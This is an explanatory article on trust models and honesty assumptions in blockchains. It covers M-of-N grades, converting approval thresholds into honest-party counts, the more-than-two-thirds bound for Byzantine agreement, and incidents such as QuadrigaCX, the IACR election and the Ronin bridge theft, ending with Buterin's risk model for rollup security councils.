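# Trust models and honesty assumptions in blockchains and AI oversight

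## What an honesty assumption is and how the scale runs

A trust model describes which people or organisations, and how many of them, must behave properly for a system to work as intended. Its central part is an honesty assumption, a condition of the form "at least M of these N parties are honest". Designers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other digital currencies, use these terms to distinguish between systems that might otherwise all be described as "depending on trust". The terms also apply to arrangements without a blockchain, such as an audit of an AI developer or a key that several officials hold jointly.

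The Canadian trading platform QuadrigaCX had about the simplest trust model there is. From 2016 its co-founder, Gerald Cotten, controlled the company alone, and customers who handed over money and digital currency had no way to check what he was doing. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's staff report, *QuadrigaCX*, Cotten opened accounts under false names, credited them with balances that did not exist and traded those balances against real customers. This accounted for about C$115 million of the missing assets. Another C$28 million was lost in unauthorised trading on outside platforms. When Quadriga collapsed in early 2019, it owed assets to more than 76,000 clients, who together lost at least C$169 million.

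A multi-signature wallet spreads that control by requiring a set number of separate key holders to sign before money can leave the account. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, keeps most of his own funds in one. His post *Ethereum Social Custody* gives the example of a wallet with six key holders, any four of whom can approve a payment. One dishonest key holder like Cotten could take nothing alone. Theft would require four holders to collude, or an outsider to fool or coerce four of them. The owner still depends on other people, but much less on any one of them.

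Buterin's 2020 essay "Trust Models", collected in *Proof of Stake*, offers a way to measure the difference. It defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". This definition is very broad. Someone who walks past strangers without keeping out of knife range trusts them, and also trusts the legal system to keep deterring stabbings. Someone who grows no food trusts that enough farmers will find it worthwhile to sell some.

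Trust then breaks down into four questions: how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many, what would motivate them to, and how badly the system fails if they don't. The answers to the first two give the scale.

### The six grades

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold copies of and extend together, under rules for agreeing on the next batch, or "block". In Bitcoin, operators called miners earn the right to add blocks by using electricity to run calculations. In Ethereum, since 2022, operators called validators have instead put up coins as a deposit, which they lose if they try to corrupt the record.

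A rollup processes transactions outside a main blockchain and reports the results back to it, so the main chain doesn't have to repeat all the work. There are two ways to catch false reports. An "optimistic" rollup treats each report as provisional, usually for about a week, during which a watcher can submit a fraud proof showing that the report contains an error. A "ZK" rollup, named for zero-knowledge cryptography, attaches a validity proof to each report. The main chain checks this mathematical proof that the computation followed the rules before it accepts the report.

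Quadriga was a 1-of-1 system, meaning everything depended on one actor. A family that leaves its only spare key with one neighbour depends on that neighbour in the same way. Buterin calls this the traditional centralised model, which blockchain designers are trying to improve on.

An N-of-N system is even worse, because every participant must behave and there is no backup if any of them fails. Buterin calls this "dystopian". A secret shared by ten colleagues stays secret only if all ten keep quiet, and adding an eleventh makes a leak more likely. In a blockchain state channel, a fixed group deals privately and puts only the outcome on the main chain. *Arbitrum 2.0*, a talk about the Arbitrum rollup, explains that the channel advances only when every member signs, so a single member who stops signing halts the private dealing for everyone.

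Some people knowingly accept this grade. *Towards new self custody best practices* (2026) steers new Bitcoin users towards wallets with two keys, both required for every payment, instead of the more common two keys out of three. It argues that three devices and their backups are more than a beginner can manage safely. The drawback is that an owner who loses either key and has no backup of it can no longer spend the money.

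Majority systems, written N/2-of-N, are more familiar. A club that decides by vote can be trusted as long as more than half of its members are honest. Blockchains work this way too. The record is sound if honest operators hold most of the mining power or most of the deposited coins, and a "51% attack" is what happens when they don't. The size of N matters a lot. Buterin regards a chain with a few dominant miners as much less interesting than one with the same rule and a wide spread of miners. Some designs need two-thirds to be honest rather than just over half.

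Further up the scale, a system needs only a small fixed number of honest participants, however many there are in total. Similarly, a mountain rescue service with two hundred volunteers works if a handful of them answer the phone. Buterin calls this few-of-N and gives data availability checks as the example. Many computers each download a few random pieces of a block to confirm that its producer has published the contents, and a modest number of honest ones will together hold enough pieces to rebuild the block.

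A 1-of-N system works if any one of its N parties is honest. If a block of flats catches fire, one resident who rings the fire brigade is enough. Fraud proofs are 1-of-N because one watcher who spots a false report can defeat it. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who co-founded the company behind Arbitrum, described the guarantee in BreakerMag's *Former White House Deputy CTO Raises $3.7 Million for Ethereum Scalability Project*: "Even if all the others are in an evil conspiracy, you're still good." Buterin puts "trusted setups" in the same class. In these ceremonies, several people jointly generate the secret numbers behind a proof system, and the result is secure if at least one of them destroys their share.

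The remaining case is 0-of-N, where nobody else's conduct matters. Examples are a shopper who counts the change at the till and a user who checks a block personally instead of trusting the miner.

All six grades simplify by treating the parties as interchangeable. The University of Bern's *How to Trust Strangers* (2021) gives the more general definition from computer science: a trust assumption specifies the failures that a system can tolerate, usually by listing the sets of participants that may fail together. One such list is "any two of the six", and another is "either of the two brothers, or both, but nobody else", which M-of-N notation cannot express. Some newer models also let each participant have a different list.

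### Why one honest party is close to none

Buterin argues that 1-of-N is much closer to 0-of-N than to either 1-of-1 or a majority, even though the user deals with one actor at a time, as in 1-of-1. If that actor disappears or becomes dishonest, the user of a 1-of-N system switches to another, whereas Quadriga's clients had nobody to switch to. Trusting one named person means relying on that person's character and circumstances. Trusting that a large group contains at least one honest person is far safer, and it gets safer as the group grows, whereas an N-of-N system gets weaker with every new member.

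Buterin also argues that moving one part of a system from 1-of-N to 0-of-N is often not worth the effort, like fitting a reinforced steel door to a house with open windows, because nearly every blockchain user already depends on few-of-N trust elsewhere. They run software that other people wrote and rely on a few competent readers having checked it for bugs.

The argument about switching is persuasive where failure is visible and another provider is available. It does not explain the trusted setup, where nobody can replace participants afterward and a conspiracy of all of them might leave no trace. The protection there comes from how unlikely it is that every participant would conspire. Every 1-of-N system also has the substantial requirement that the one honest party be able to notice the problem and act on it.

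### What "honest" requires

"Honest" is shorthand in these assumptions. Felten explains in *Trust-efficient design* that honest parties have to aspire to do the right thing, be able to do it, and be willing to put in the effort. A key holder who means well but has lost the key is therefore not honest in this sense, and neither is one who has the key but never reads the messages. Felten's template for a trust assumption is "if [some party] is dishonest, then [some bad outcome] can happen", so the designer has to name both the party and the outcome.

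In Nexus' *Honesty in Crypto*, the text of a 2025 talk, a cryptographer complains that the field sorts participants into "honest" and "corrupt" as if these were moral classes, when it only measures whether they follow the rules. Real participants don't fit well into either category. The operator of one computer on the network may be an organisation with dozens of employees, whose openness to corruption varies from year to year. A computer may also break the rules because its software is faulty, without anyone acting maliciously.

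Buterin's third question is about motives. He calls looking for errors in an optimistic rollup "slightly altruistic" work by default, and how altruistic it is depends on how heavy the computation is. Helping strangers withdraw their money from a ZK rollup becomes ordinary self-interest once the software lets them pay a tiny fee for the help. Relying on self-interest can protect a network in cases where good conduct alone would not. The Nexus talk cites a classic result that a network secured by deposits can reach agreement if more than two-thirds of the deposited coins are in honest hands. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden showed in 2024 that penalties can discourage operators from backing two conflicting versions of the record even when only a third of the coins are in honest hands. The speaker then asked why anyone should assume that even a third are honestly held.

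### Safety and liveness

A system can fail its users in two ways. In a safety failure, something happens that the system was meant to prevent, such as a theft or a false entry in the record. In a liveness failure, something that should happen does not, as when a withdrawal sits unprocessed or a payment never gets into a block. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* deals with attackers who want only a liveness failure and try to stop the rollup from confirming any result at all.

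Quadriga's customers relied on one man, Gerald Cotten, for both safety and liveness. After his death, many people believed that the coins still existed but that nobody else could access them, which would have been a permanent liveness failure. Ontario Securities Commission staff concluded that most of the money had been lost to fraud while Cotten was alive.

The same system often earns different grades for the two promises. With the two-key Bitcoin wallet, getting money out takes both key holders, while stopping a theft takes only one who refuses to sign. (The number of approvals an action needs and the number of honest parties a promise needs are separate counts, and people mix them up constantly.) Buterin grades several designs for moving work off a main blockchain in this two-part way:

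| Design | Who must behave for liveness | Who must behave for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or state channel | 1-of-1: the counterparty | Majority of the main chain |
| Plasma (an older relative of the rollup), one operator | 1-of-1: the operator | Majority of the main chain |
| Plasma, elected operators | Majority of the operators | Majority of the main chain |
| Optimistic rollup | 1-of-1 or a majority of the operators, depending on the design | Majority of the main chain |
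| ZK rollup | 1-of-N among the rollup's own participants | Nobody |
| ZK rollup with an easier method of withdrawal | Nobody | Nobody |

These entries follow the book. HackerNoon's *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, a web copy of the essay, has the labels in this list out of place. A reader who takes that copy at face value will find the ZK rollup's grades printed after the words "Optimistic rollup", and will conclude that optimistic rollups cannot suffer a safety failure. (The book has a smaller slip of its own and dates the essay to 2021.)

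The table lists the optimistic rollup as needing an honest majority for safety, even though the fraud proofs it depends on are 1-of-N. The rollup probably has to meet both conditions. One honest watcher has to find the error, and the main chain, which relies on an honest majority, has to accept the watcher's proof rather than block it. The table shows the stricter condition.

The "nobody" entries also deserve some caution. A validity proof shows that a set of records follows the rules. As the Nexus speaker points out, it cannot rule out that a participant is withholding a block or that more than one valid version of the record is circulating. These grades also apply to designs on paper, while running systems tend to have people who can change the code.

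A working system usually rests on several assumptions at once, and Felten looks for ways to limit the risk they add. *Trust-efficient design* recommends making the same assumption twice rather than making two different ones. Suppose a rollup hires one outside service to store its data and recruits a separate group to check its results, and a failure of either would break the system. Its users then carry two risks, but they would carry only one if the same parties did both jobs on the same terms.

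### The dispute over the word "trust"

Buterin (2015) wrote in *Visions, Part 2* that the average enthusiast, if asked for the main advantage of blockchains, would say that they do not require trust. Scholars have argued about that claim ever since. *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, a review of the academic literature, finds that one camp takes "trustless" more or less literally, while the other argues that trust has only moved from bankers to software developers, miners and currency exchanges. "Trust Models" sides with the second camp on the facts, conceding that no blockchain application is ever fully trustless, but still aims to get closer.

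Trustlessness is still an official goal of the Ethereum Foundation, which published a manifesto on trustless design, co-written by Buterin, in November 2025 (Squiffs and Capozzalo, *How 'Trustless' Is Crypto, Really?*, 2025). Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles* (2025) quotes one of its principles, "no indispensable intermediaries". On the scale, that principle rules out 1-of-1 and N-of-N but allows 1-of-N, where intermediaries exist and any of them can be replaced.

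EJ Spode's *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model* makes a more basic complaint directly against Buterin, that none of this is about trust. In Spode's example, I can predict that everyone who reads an article has been to the bathroom that day, but it would be odd to say that I trust them to have gone. Trusting people means expecting them to keep to a norm even when they have reason to break it. Spode gives the case of a developer known as Chef Nomi, who walked away from the SushiSwap project with $14 million of its development funds and later returned the money. Before Nomi took the money, many people had presumably trusted Nomi in this sense, expecting the developer to leave it alone despite the temptation.

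Most philosophers would agree with Spode about the word "trust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that they generally take trust to be reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what. Annette Baier holds that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, whereas they are only disappointed when something they merely relied on fails, such as an alarm clock. A minority hold what the entry calls the "risk-assessment" view, that trusting people is just judging the risk of relying on them to be low. Critics object that this view leaves no difference between trust and mere reliance.

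That objection doesn't undermine a grading scale, because the scale only has to measure reliance. If four of six key holders refuse to steal, the money is equally safe whether they refuse out of friendship, fear of prison or lack of interest. Some scholars now treat the distinction as useful in its own right. *Trustless Strategic Communication* (2026) draws on both the philosophers' idea of "reliance without trust" and blockchain models to develop a theory of how organisations can communicate with a public that does not trust them. Spode's point about temptation still applies to reliance, though. A developer who would leave ten thousand dollars alone may not leave a million, so a forecast of good behaviour has to state how much the person could steal, which belongs under the question about motives.

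Computer security had a similar quarrel long before. In the 1980s, a "trusted" component was one whose failure could break the system's security, and a "trustworthy" component was one with evidence that it would not fail. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, sums up the older usage by saying that trusted components "are those that can hurt you", and advises researchers to drop the word because the public will always hear it as praise. The scale makes sense if "trust" is read in the older way, because it records how many parties would have to go wrong together before the user gets hurt.

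Spode has another objection, which a change of vocabulary does not answer. Somebody has to verify that a system has the grade its designers advertise. Few users can read the code, so they take the word of an auditor or a technically minded friend, and a complicated enough system might need several auditors who all have to be right. Spode calls this the metaTrust problem. Buterin partly concedes it in his remark about the open windows, but he treats the checking of software as few-of-N, which holds only where several capable people actually check. A customer who has only one auditor's report relies on that auditor in the way that Quadriga's clients relied on Cotten, even if the report describes a system that needs just one honest participant in a million.

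## Stating the assumption: approvals needed and honest parties needed

Checking an advertised grade requires first writing out the claim behind it. The claim should name a harm, the parties who could cause it, and the rule that combines their choices into an outcome.

A failed election in 2025 shows the risk of considering only one harm. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society for researchers who design and break codes, held the vote through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three members of the election committee each held part of the key for reading the result, as trustees. On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key. Helios needed a contribution from all three, so nobody could read the result, and the association voided the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, members had spent a month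 voting to fill seven positions.

The parties here are the three trustees, and the rule is that all of them must contribute. There are at least two harms. The trustees could get together and read how individual members voted, or the result could stay locked. Felten's template from *Trust-efficient design* gives a separate sentence for each:

- If all three trustees are dishonest, they can read individual votes.
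- If any one trustee is dishonest, the result can become unreadable.

In terms of honest parties needed, the first sentence means that votes stay secret if one of the three trustees is honest (1-of-3). The second means that members get a result only if all three are honest (3-of-3). The same three trustees are therefore near the top of the scale for secrecy and at the bottom for getting a result. In its notice, the association explained that the design stopped any two trustees from colluding to read the votes. That protection also meant that any one trustee could accidentally ruin the election.

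The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The trustee was no longer honest in Felten's sense, but the lost key broke only one of the two promises. A trustee with no key protects the secrecy of the ballots as well as one who refuses to cooperate, provided nobody else has found the key. A signer who approves every request without reading it has the opposite effect, because they never hold up a legitimate payment but offer no protection against theft. Someone can therefore count as honest for one harm and dishonest for another, and a single assumption covering both would hide this.

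### From approvals to honest parties

A "3-of-5 wallet" is named for the number of approvals it requires, not the number of honest parties it needs. Simple arithmetic converts one number into the other.

Suppose an action happens whenever t of N parties approve it. Let H be the number of honest parties, who approve rightful actions and refuse wrongful ones. In the worst case, the others approve every wrongful action and refuse every rightful one.

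A wrongful action can then collect at most N − H approvals, all from dishonest parties. It fails if N − H is less than t. In whole numbers, that means a wrongful action is prevented if

H ≥ N − t + 1.

A rightful action can count only on the H honest approvals, so it goes through if

H ≥ t.

Buterin's four-of-six wallet has N = 6 and t = 4. Three honest holders are enough to prevent a theft, and the owner needs four to make a payment. With five parties, the results are:

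| Approval rule | Honest parties needed to prevent a wrongful action | Honest parties needed to carry out a rightful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 (N-of-N honesty) | 1 (1-of-N honesty) |
| 3-of-5 | 3 (a majority) | 3 (a majority) |
| 5-of-5 | 1 (1-of-N honesty) | 5 (N-of-N honesty) |

In a 5-of-5 wallet, as in the two-key Bitcoin wallet, one honest party can stop a theft. The N-of-N grade that Buterin calls dystopian applies to this wallet only when the parties want to get a transaction approved, because that takes all five of them. Under a 1-of-5 rule, any one party can approve a transaction alone, so preventing theft depends on all five being honest.

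N − t + 1 is also the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops an action. Honest parties prevent a theft by forming one, but a dishonest group of the same size can block every action. The rating site L2BEAT expects security councils that can override a rollup's code to require 75% approval. On a council of eight with that threshold, any three members can block a decision.

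The two requirements always add up to N + 1, as each row of the table shows. Requiring one more approval reduces the number of honest parties needed to prevent theft by one and increases the number needed for rightful actions by one. To guarantee both, a system needs as many honest parties as the larger of the two numbers. That number is smallest when t is a bare majority, so no choice of t can guarantee both with fewer than a majority of honest parties.

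The IACR said it would move towards the middle of the table by adopting a 2-out-of-3 rule for managing keys, and would give trustees a written procedure. It also replaced the trustee Moti Yung, who had resigned, with Michel Abdalla, and scheduled a new vote with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each promise needs two honest trustees. Losing one key no longer prevents the count, but two colluding trustees can now read the votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. That seems a sensible trade for a society electing its own officers, since ordinary carelessness had just forced it to rerun an election.

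The number of approvals a rule requires also depends on which outcome counts as the action. Under Buterin's proposal for pausing AI hardware, the machines run only while three signatures keep arriving. This is a 3-of-3 rule for continuing and a 1-of-3 rule for stopping, because any one signer can stop the machines by withholding a signature. A written assumption should therefore include what happens if nobody acts.

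### Secrets, wrong answers and combined rules

A shared secret can involve a harm that neither formula covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a small example by Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*. The secret is a number from 0 to 10, and its owner wants to divide it among five friends so that any three can recover it and any two learn nothing. The owner hides the secret, 6, in the formula

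p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x²,

with arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock wraps around at 12. The secret is the value at x = 0. The five friends receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points fix a curve of this type, so three friends can work back to the secret. Two points leave every possible secret equally open, because each of the eleven candidates fits some curve through them.

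This is a 3-of-5 rule if we count approvals. Brandão and colleagues count the compromised parties that a scheme can tolerate, and write "f-out-of-n" with f = 2. Someone used to wallets could easily misread "2-out-of-5" as letting any two friends open the secret, so the notation is clear only if the writer says what the first number counts.

A dishonest friend can also make the group recover the wrong secret. The first three friends can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third: 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. If the third friend hands in a 7 instead of a 6, they get 7 and can't detect the mistake from the three numbers alone. The secret stays hidden even if two of the five friends are dishonest, but these three can only be sure of recovering it correctly if all three are honest. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this by letting the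 friends check one another's shares.

NIST's longer report, *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), warns against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. Splitting a key gives an attacker more targets, and a scheme can strengthen one security property while weakening another.

Many real rules combine several groups. *Consensus in blockchains* (Cachin, 2024) describes a vault at the digital currency exchange Coinbase that needs approval from one offline party, a set number of human approvers (5 of 20, for example) and every one of a group of servers. A single "M-of-N" label would omit most of this rule, but the two formulas still work if applied to each group separately. A thief needs approval from all three groups, so a theft fails if the offline party, at least 16 of the 20 approvers or at least one server is honest.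 A rightful payment also needs approval from all three, which takes an honest offline party, at least five honest approvers and a full set of honest servers.

### Why agreement needs more than two-thirds

Both formulas assume that honest parties can recognise a wrongful action and so will all refuse it. That holds for theft from a wallet, but not when many computers keep a shared record and someone tries to spend the same coin twice, paying it to Alice in one entry and to Bob in another. Each entry looks fine on its own, so some honest computers may hear about Alice's payment first and approve it while others approve Bob's, and a dishonest computer can approve both.

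A party is Byzantine if it may do anything, including lying, staying silent and colluding with others. Suppose that at most f of N parties are Byzantine, and that an entry becomes final once q parties (a quorum) have approved it. The value of q must satisfy two conditions, availability and consistency, which *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) states in a more general form.

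For availability, the system must keep working even if all f Byzantine parties stay silent. The remaining parties have to be enough for a quorum:

N − f ≥ q.

For consistency, any two quorums must have an honest party in common, because an honest party will not approve two conflicting entries. Two groups of q drawn from N parties share at least 2q − N members. This overlap has to be larger than the number of Byzantine parties:

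2q − N > f.

The first condition says that q is at most N − f. Putting that largest value into the second gives 2(N − f) − N > f, which simplifies to

N > 3f.

So the total number of parties must be more than three times the number of faulty ones, which means more than two-thirds must be honest.

The smallest case is four parties with one Byzantine. Availability requires the quorum q to be at most 3, and consistency requires 2q to be more than 5, so q must be 3. The three honest parties can cast one vote each and the Byzantine party can cast two, one for each conflicting entry. That makes five votes, and finalising both entries would take six.

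With three parties and one of them Byzantine, q can be at most 2 and must be at least 3, so no quorum size works. A different protocol would not help either. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) explains the 1988 proof by comparing three situations in which parties A, B and C must settle on either 1 or 0.

1. C has crashed, and A and B both start with 1. They cannot wait for C forever, so they settle on 1.
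2. A has crashed, and B and C both start with 0. They settle on 0.
3. Nobody has crashed, but messages between A and C are running late, and B is Byzantine. B behaves towards A as if its starting value were 1 and towards C as if it were 0.

A cannot distinguish the third situation from the first, so A decides on 1. C cannot distinguish it from the second, so C decides on 0. The two honest parties therefore reach opposite decisions. The same argument works if A, B and C are groups of equal size, so agreement is impossible whenever a third or more of the parties may be Byzantine. Protocol designers still work within this limit. For example, *Simple-IT* (2026), a protocol built for speed, assumes that fewer than a third of the parties are faulty.

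The proof depends on B lying and on the messages between A and C being delayed for an unpredictable time. If either condition is missing, the bound relaxes.

If parties may crash but never lie, two quorums only need to share any one member, since no member would approve both entries. The consistency condition becomes 2q − N > 0. Combining it with the availability condition gives N > 2f, so a bare majority of working parties is enough.

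The same improvement is possible on a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time. A can then wait for C's message and find out that B has been telling them different things. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for such networks that tolerates f Byzantine parties out of 2f + 1, using digital signatures to show who sent what. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) gives one protocol that tolerates just under half of the parties being faulty on a synchronous network, and another that tolerates just under a third without that timing guarantee.

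The usual setting for the stricter bound is "partial synchrony". *SoK* (2023), a survey of such protocols, describes two versions. In one, message delays have an unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but starts to hold only after some unknown time. Many protocols for this setting, including the much-copied PBFT, stay safe however late messages arrive. A long delay stops progress until the network recovers, which is a liveness failure, but doesn't create two conflicting records.

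Special hardware can also help, if it prevents a party from telling different people different things. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) shows that a mixed group under partial synchrony needs at least 3f + 1 parties in total, or 2f + 1 parties restricted by such hardware, to tolerate f failures.

The synchronous case is something like a committee meeting in one room, where everybody hears what everybody else is told. A, B and C are much more like three offices that communicate by letter, with one passing messages between the other two. An honesty assumption for a group that has to agree should therefore specify how its members communicate, because seven members can tolerate three liars when they meet in one room but only two when they communicate by letter.

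Designers can still change the quorum to make one failure harder to cause and the other easier. With 100 parties and a quorum of 67, the system can withstand 33 Byzantine parties without producing conflicting entries or halting. With a quorum of 80, it would take at least 60 Byzantine parties to produce conflicting entries, but 21 silent parties could halt the system.

### Different observers, different grades

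All of these calculations assume that everyone shares one view of who might misbehave. Cachin and Tackmann object that trust is subjective, and the IACR election illustrates this. Suppose one voter suspects two particular trustees of wanting to read the ballots, and another suspects only one. Under the old 3-of-3 rule, both could consider their votes secret. Under a 2-of-3 rule, only the second could. Both voters understand the rule correctly, but they suspect different numbers of trustees. A grade is always relative to an observer, so anyone who writes down an assumption for others to use should say whose judgement of the parties it reflects.

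Some networks use asymmetric trust, in which each participant chooses which others it relies on and which combinations of them it thinks might fail together. The blockchains Stellar and Ripple's XRP Ledger were the first to try something like this. On Ripple, each computer that checks transactions has a list of others that its operator believes will not conspire to defraud it, and it counts only their votes.

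Participants with very different lists can reach different decisions. Early work on Ripple suggested that any two lists needed to overlap by at least 20%. As Cachin and Tackmann recount, an independent analysis raised the figure to more than 40%, and a later paper by Chase and MacBrough put it at 90%. They also found a case in which the network could get stuck even with 99% overlap, which in effect means that everybody needs the same list. In his 2024 talk, Cachin mentions a default list of 35 computers, published by the XRP Ledger Foundation, which participants are free to replace "in principle", though in practice they had less freedom to differ than the design suggested.

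Later designs have a firmer mathematical basis. Cachin gives an example with six computers in a ring. Each computer assumes that it will not fail itself, that either of its neighbours may fail but only alone, and that any two of the three computers further away may fail together. A uniform rule for six parties tolerates only one Byzantine failure, because N must be more than 3f, whereas each computer in the ring also allows for some pairs of failures.

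If the computers are numbered 1 to 6 and computers 3 and 4 turn Byzantine, both failures are far from computers 1 and 6, so their assumptions hold. Cachin calls such participants "wise". Computers 2 and 5 each have a failed neighbour and a second failure that they had ruled out. They are "naive" because they follow the rules, but their assumptions were wrong and others may cheat them. The guarantees cover only wise participants. Under a shared assumption, participants are either all wise or all naive.

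The extra tolerance is less useful than it looks. In *Symmetry all the way down*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) rank participants by how many levels of their reliance on others hold up. A working participant has depth 1 if at least one of its quorums consists entirely of working participants, and depth 2 if the members of such a quorum all have depth 1 themselves. Computer 1 has a quorum made up of computers 1, 2, 5 and 6, all of which are working. But computers 2 and 5 have no quorum made up entirely of working computers, so computers 1 and 6 get no further than depth 1.

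At depth 1, participants can manage only simple tasks, such as making sure that no two of them accept different versions of the same message. Agreeing on a shared record requires a depth of at least 2, and the best known protocol needs depth 10. If any two of the six computers are Byzantine, no participant in the ring has a depth greater than 1. The ring can therefore tolerate one failure when keeping a shared record, the same number as under the uniform rule.

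Amores-Sesar and colleagues proved that this holds in general. From any set of private assumptions, they can construct a single shared one that covers every pattern of failures in which agreement was possible. A group that must make joint decisions therefore gains no resilience from letting its members rely on different people. Observers who decide only for themselves, like the two voters, do not need a shared list and can each work out their own grade.

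## Counting independent parties and calculating the chance of failure

The formulas for honest parties treat every key as a separate party. The March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows what can happen when one company can access several keys.

A bridge moves digital money between blockchains, usually by locking coins on one and issuing matching copies on the other. The Ronin bridge, which served players of the game Axie Infinity, released money when five of its nine validators signed, so in theory a thief had to corrupt five validators. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, chose five because some validators kept falling behind the chain or getting stuck.

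Sky Mavis ran four of the validators. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the operator's post-mortem, traces the fifth signature to an arrangement made in November 2021. A rush of users had overloaded the network, and Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a separate body with one validator, to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took over its four validators. They then used the unrevoked permission to get the DAO's signature. They withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

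The bridge required five of nine signatures, but two organisations held enough keys to provide them, and in practice one break-in was enough. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* has a counting rule for security councils that would have exposed most of this weakness. It counts all the addresses of one entity as a single party, and takes the real threshold to be the smallest number of entities whose keys add up to the required signatures. For Ronin that number is two. The rule would still have missed the leftover permission, because the DAO was a separate entity with its own key.

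Sky Mavis blamed the "small validator set" and planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100. Extra validators help only if other people control them. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a company that ran 11 of them could empty the bridge alone, which Sky Mavis could not have done with its own four keys. Sky Mavis also immediately raised the threshold from five to eight, which probably did more to prevent another theft, but meant that every withdrawal would be delayed if any two validators stopped working.

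### Looking for what the parties share

Many other bridges have lost money in this way. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 attacks and near misses between June 2021 and July 2026. In 11, the attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release. Those 11 cost $1,095 million, more than any other type of failure in which the code worked as written.

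The paper rates a bridge by whether its verifiers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other blockchain. The worst of the four results sets the score, so seven signers at seven companies would score badly if most of them used the same infrastructure account. The paper notes that "distinct addresses do not establish independence" and that the blockchain's own data often cannot show whether signers are independent. At two of the bridges, Mixin and AFX, a single operator kept the signing keys in one place, and nobody could have seen this from the chain.

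People with separate keys may also rely on the same tool. Transfers at the exchange Bybit needed signatures from several employees, who all used an outside signing service called Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers in February 2025 compromised the workstation of a Safe{Wallet} developer, got into the service's cloud account and manipulated its user interface. When an interface shows signers false information, reading it carefully adds no protection.

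One deception may also work on several people. Drift, a platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member security council, any two of whom could approve an action. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes how attackers in 2026 got two members to sign, in advance and without realising it, transactions that handed over control of the platform.

### The binomial formula

Once the parties have been counted properly, it is possible to estimate how often too many of them will fail. The usual calculation assumes that they fail independently, meaning that one party's failure makes no other party's failure more or less likely. If each of N parties fails with probability p, the chance that exactly i of them fail is

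C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i parties out of N. The second factor is the chance that all the picked parties fail, and the third is the chance that none of the others do. The chance that at least k parties fail is the sum of the results for every i from k to N.

The three trustees in the cryptographers' election make a small example. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing, where failing covers both losing a key and colluding to read the votes. The chance that at least two fail is

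3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Under the association's new 2-of-3 rule, this is the chance of losing the result and also the chance of a leak. Under the old 3-of-3 rule, the chance of losing the result was 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, because a single failure was enough, while a leak needed all three trustees and had a 0.1% chance. On these made-up figures, the new rule makes another ruined election about ten times less likely and a leak 28 times more likely.

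### Buterin's model of security councils

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, uses the same formula to work out how much power a rollup should give its security council. The council exists because the proof system, the software that decides whether the rollup's reports are valid, may contain a bug that would let a thief take the users' money. But council members can be hacked or corrupted too. Buterin compares three designs, known as stages:

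- **Stage 0:** four of seven council members can overrule the proof system.
- **Stage 1:** six of eight members can overrule it.
- **Stage 2:** the council may act only on provable bugs, and the model leaves it out altogether.

Each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning it signs wrongful actions and fails to sign rightful ones. The formulas for honest parties assume the same worst case.

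A stage 0 rollup fails if at least four of its seven council members break. The binomial probability of this is 0.2728%, nearly all of it from cases in which exactly four break. The quality of the proof system makes no difference, because the council can always overrule it.

A stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. If six or more of the eight council members break, which has a 0.0023% chance, they can force through a false result by themselves. If the proof system breaks, the council needs six signatures to correct the error, so three broken members can block the correction. The chance that at least three of the eight break is 3.81%.

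A stage 2 rollup fails whenever its proof system does. Writing q for the chance of that, the three risks are:

- Stage 0: 0.2728%
- Stage 1: 3.81% × q + 0.0023%
- Stage 2: q

(The stage 1 sum counts a few cases twice, but too few to affect the results.)

The best design changes where two of these risks are equal. Stages 0 and 1 are equally risky when 3.81% × q + 0.0023% = 0.2728%, which gives q ≈ 7.1%. Stages 1 and 2 are equally risky when q = 3.81% × q + 0.0023%, which gives q ≈ 0.0024%. The table shows values on either side of these points.

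| Chance that the proof system breaks | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 2 fails | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% | Stage 0 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% | Stage 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% | Stage 2 |

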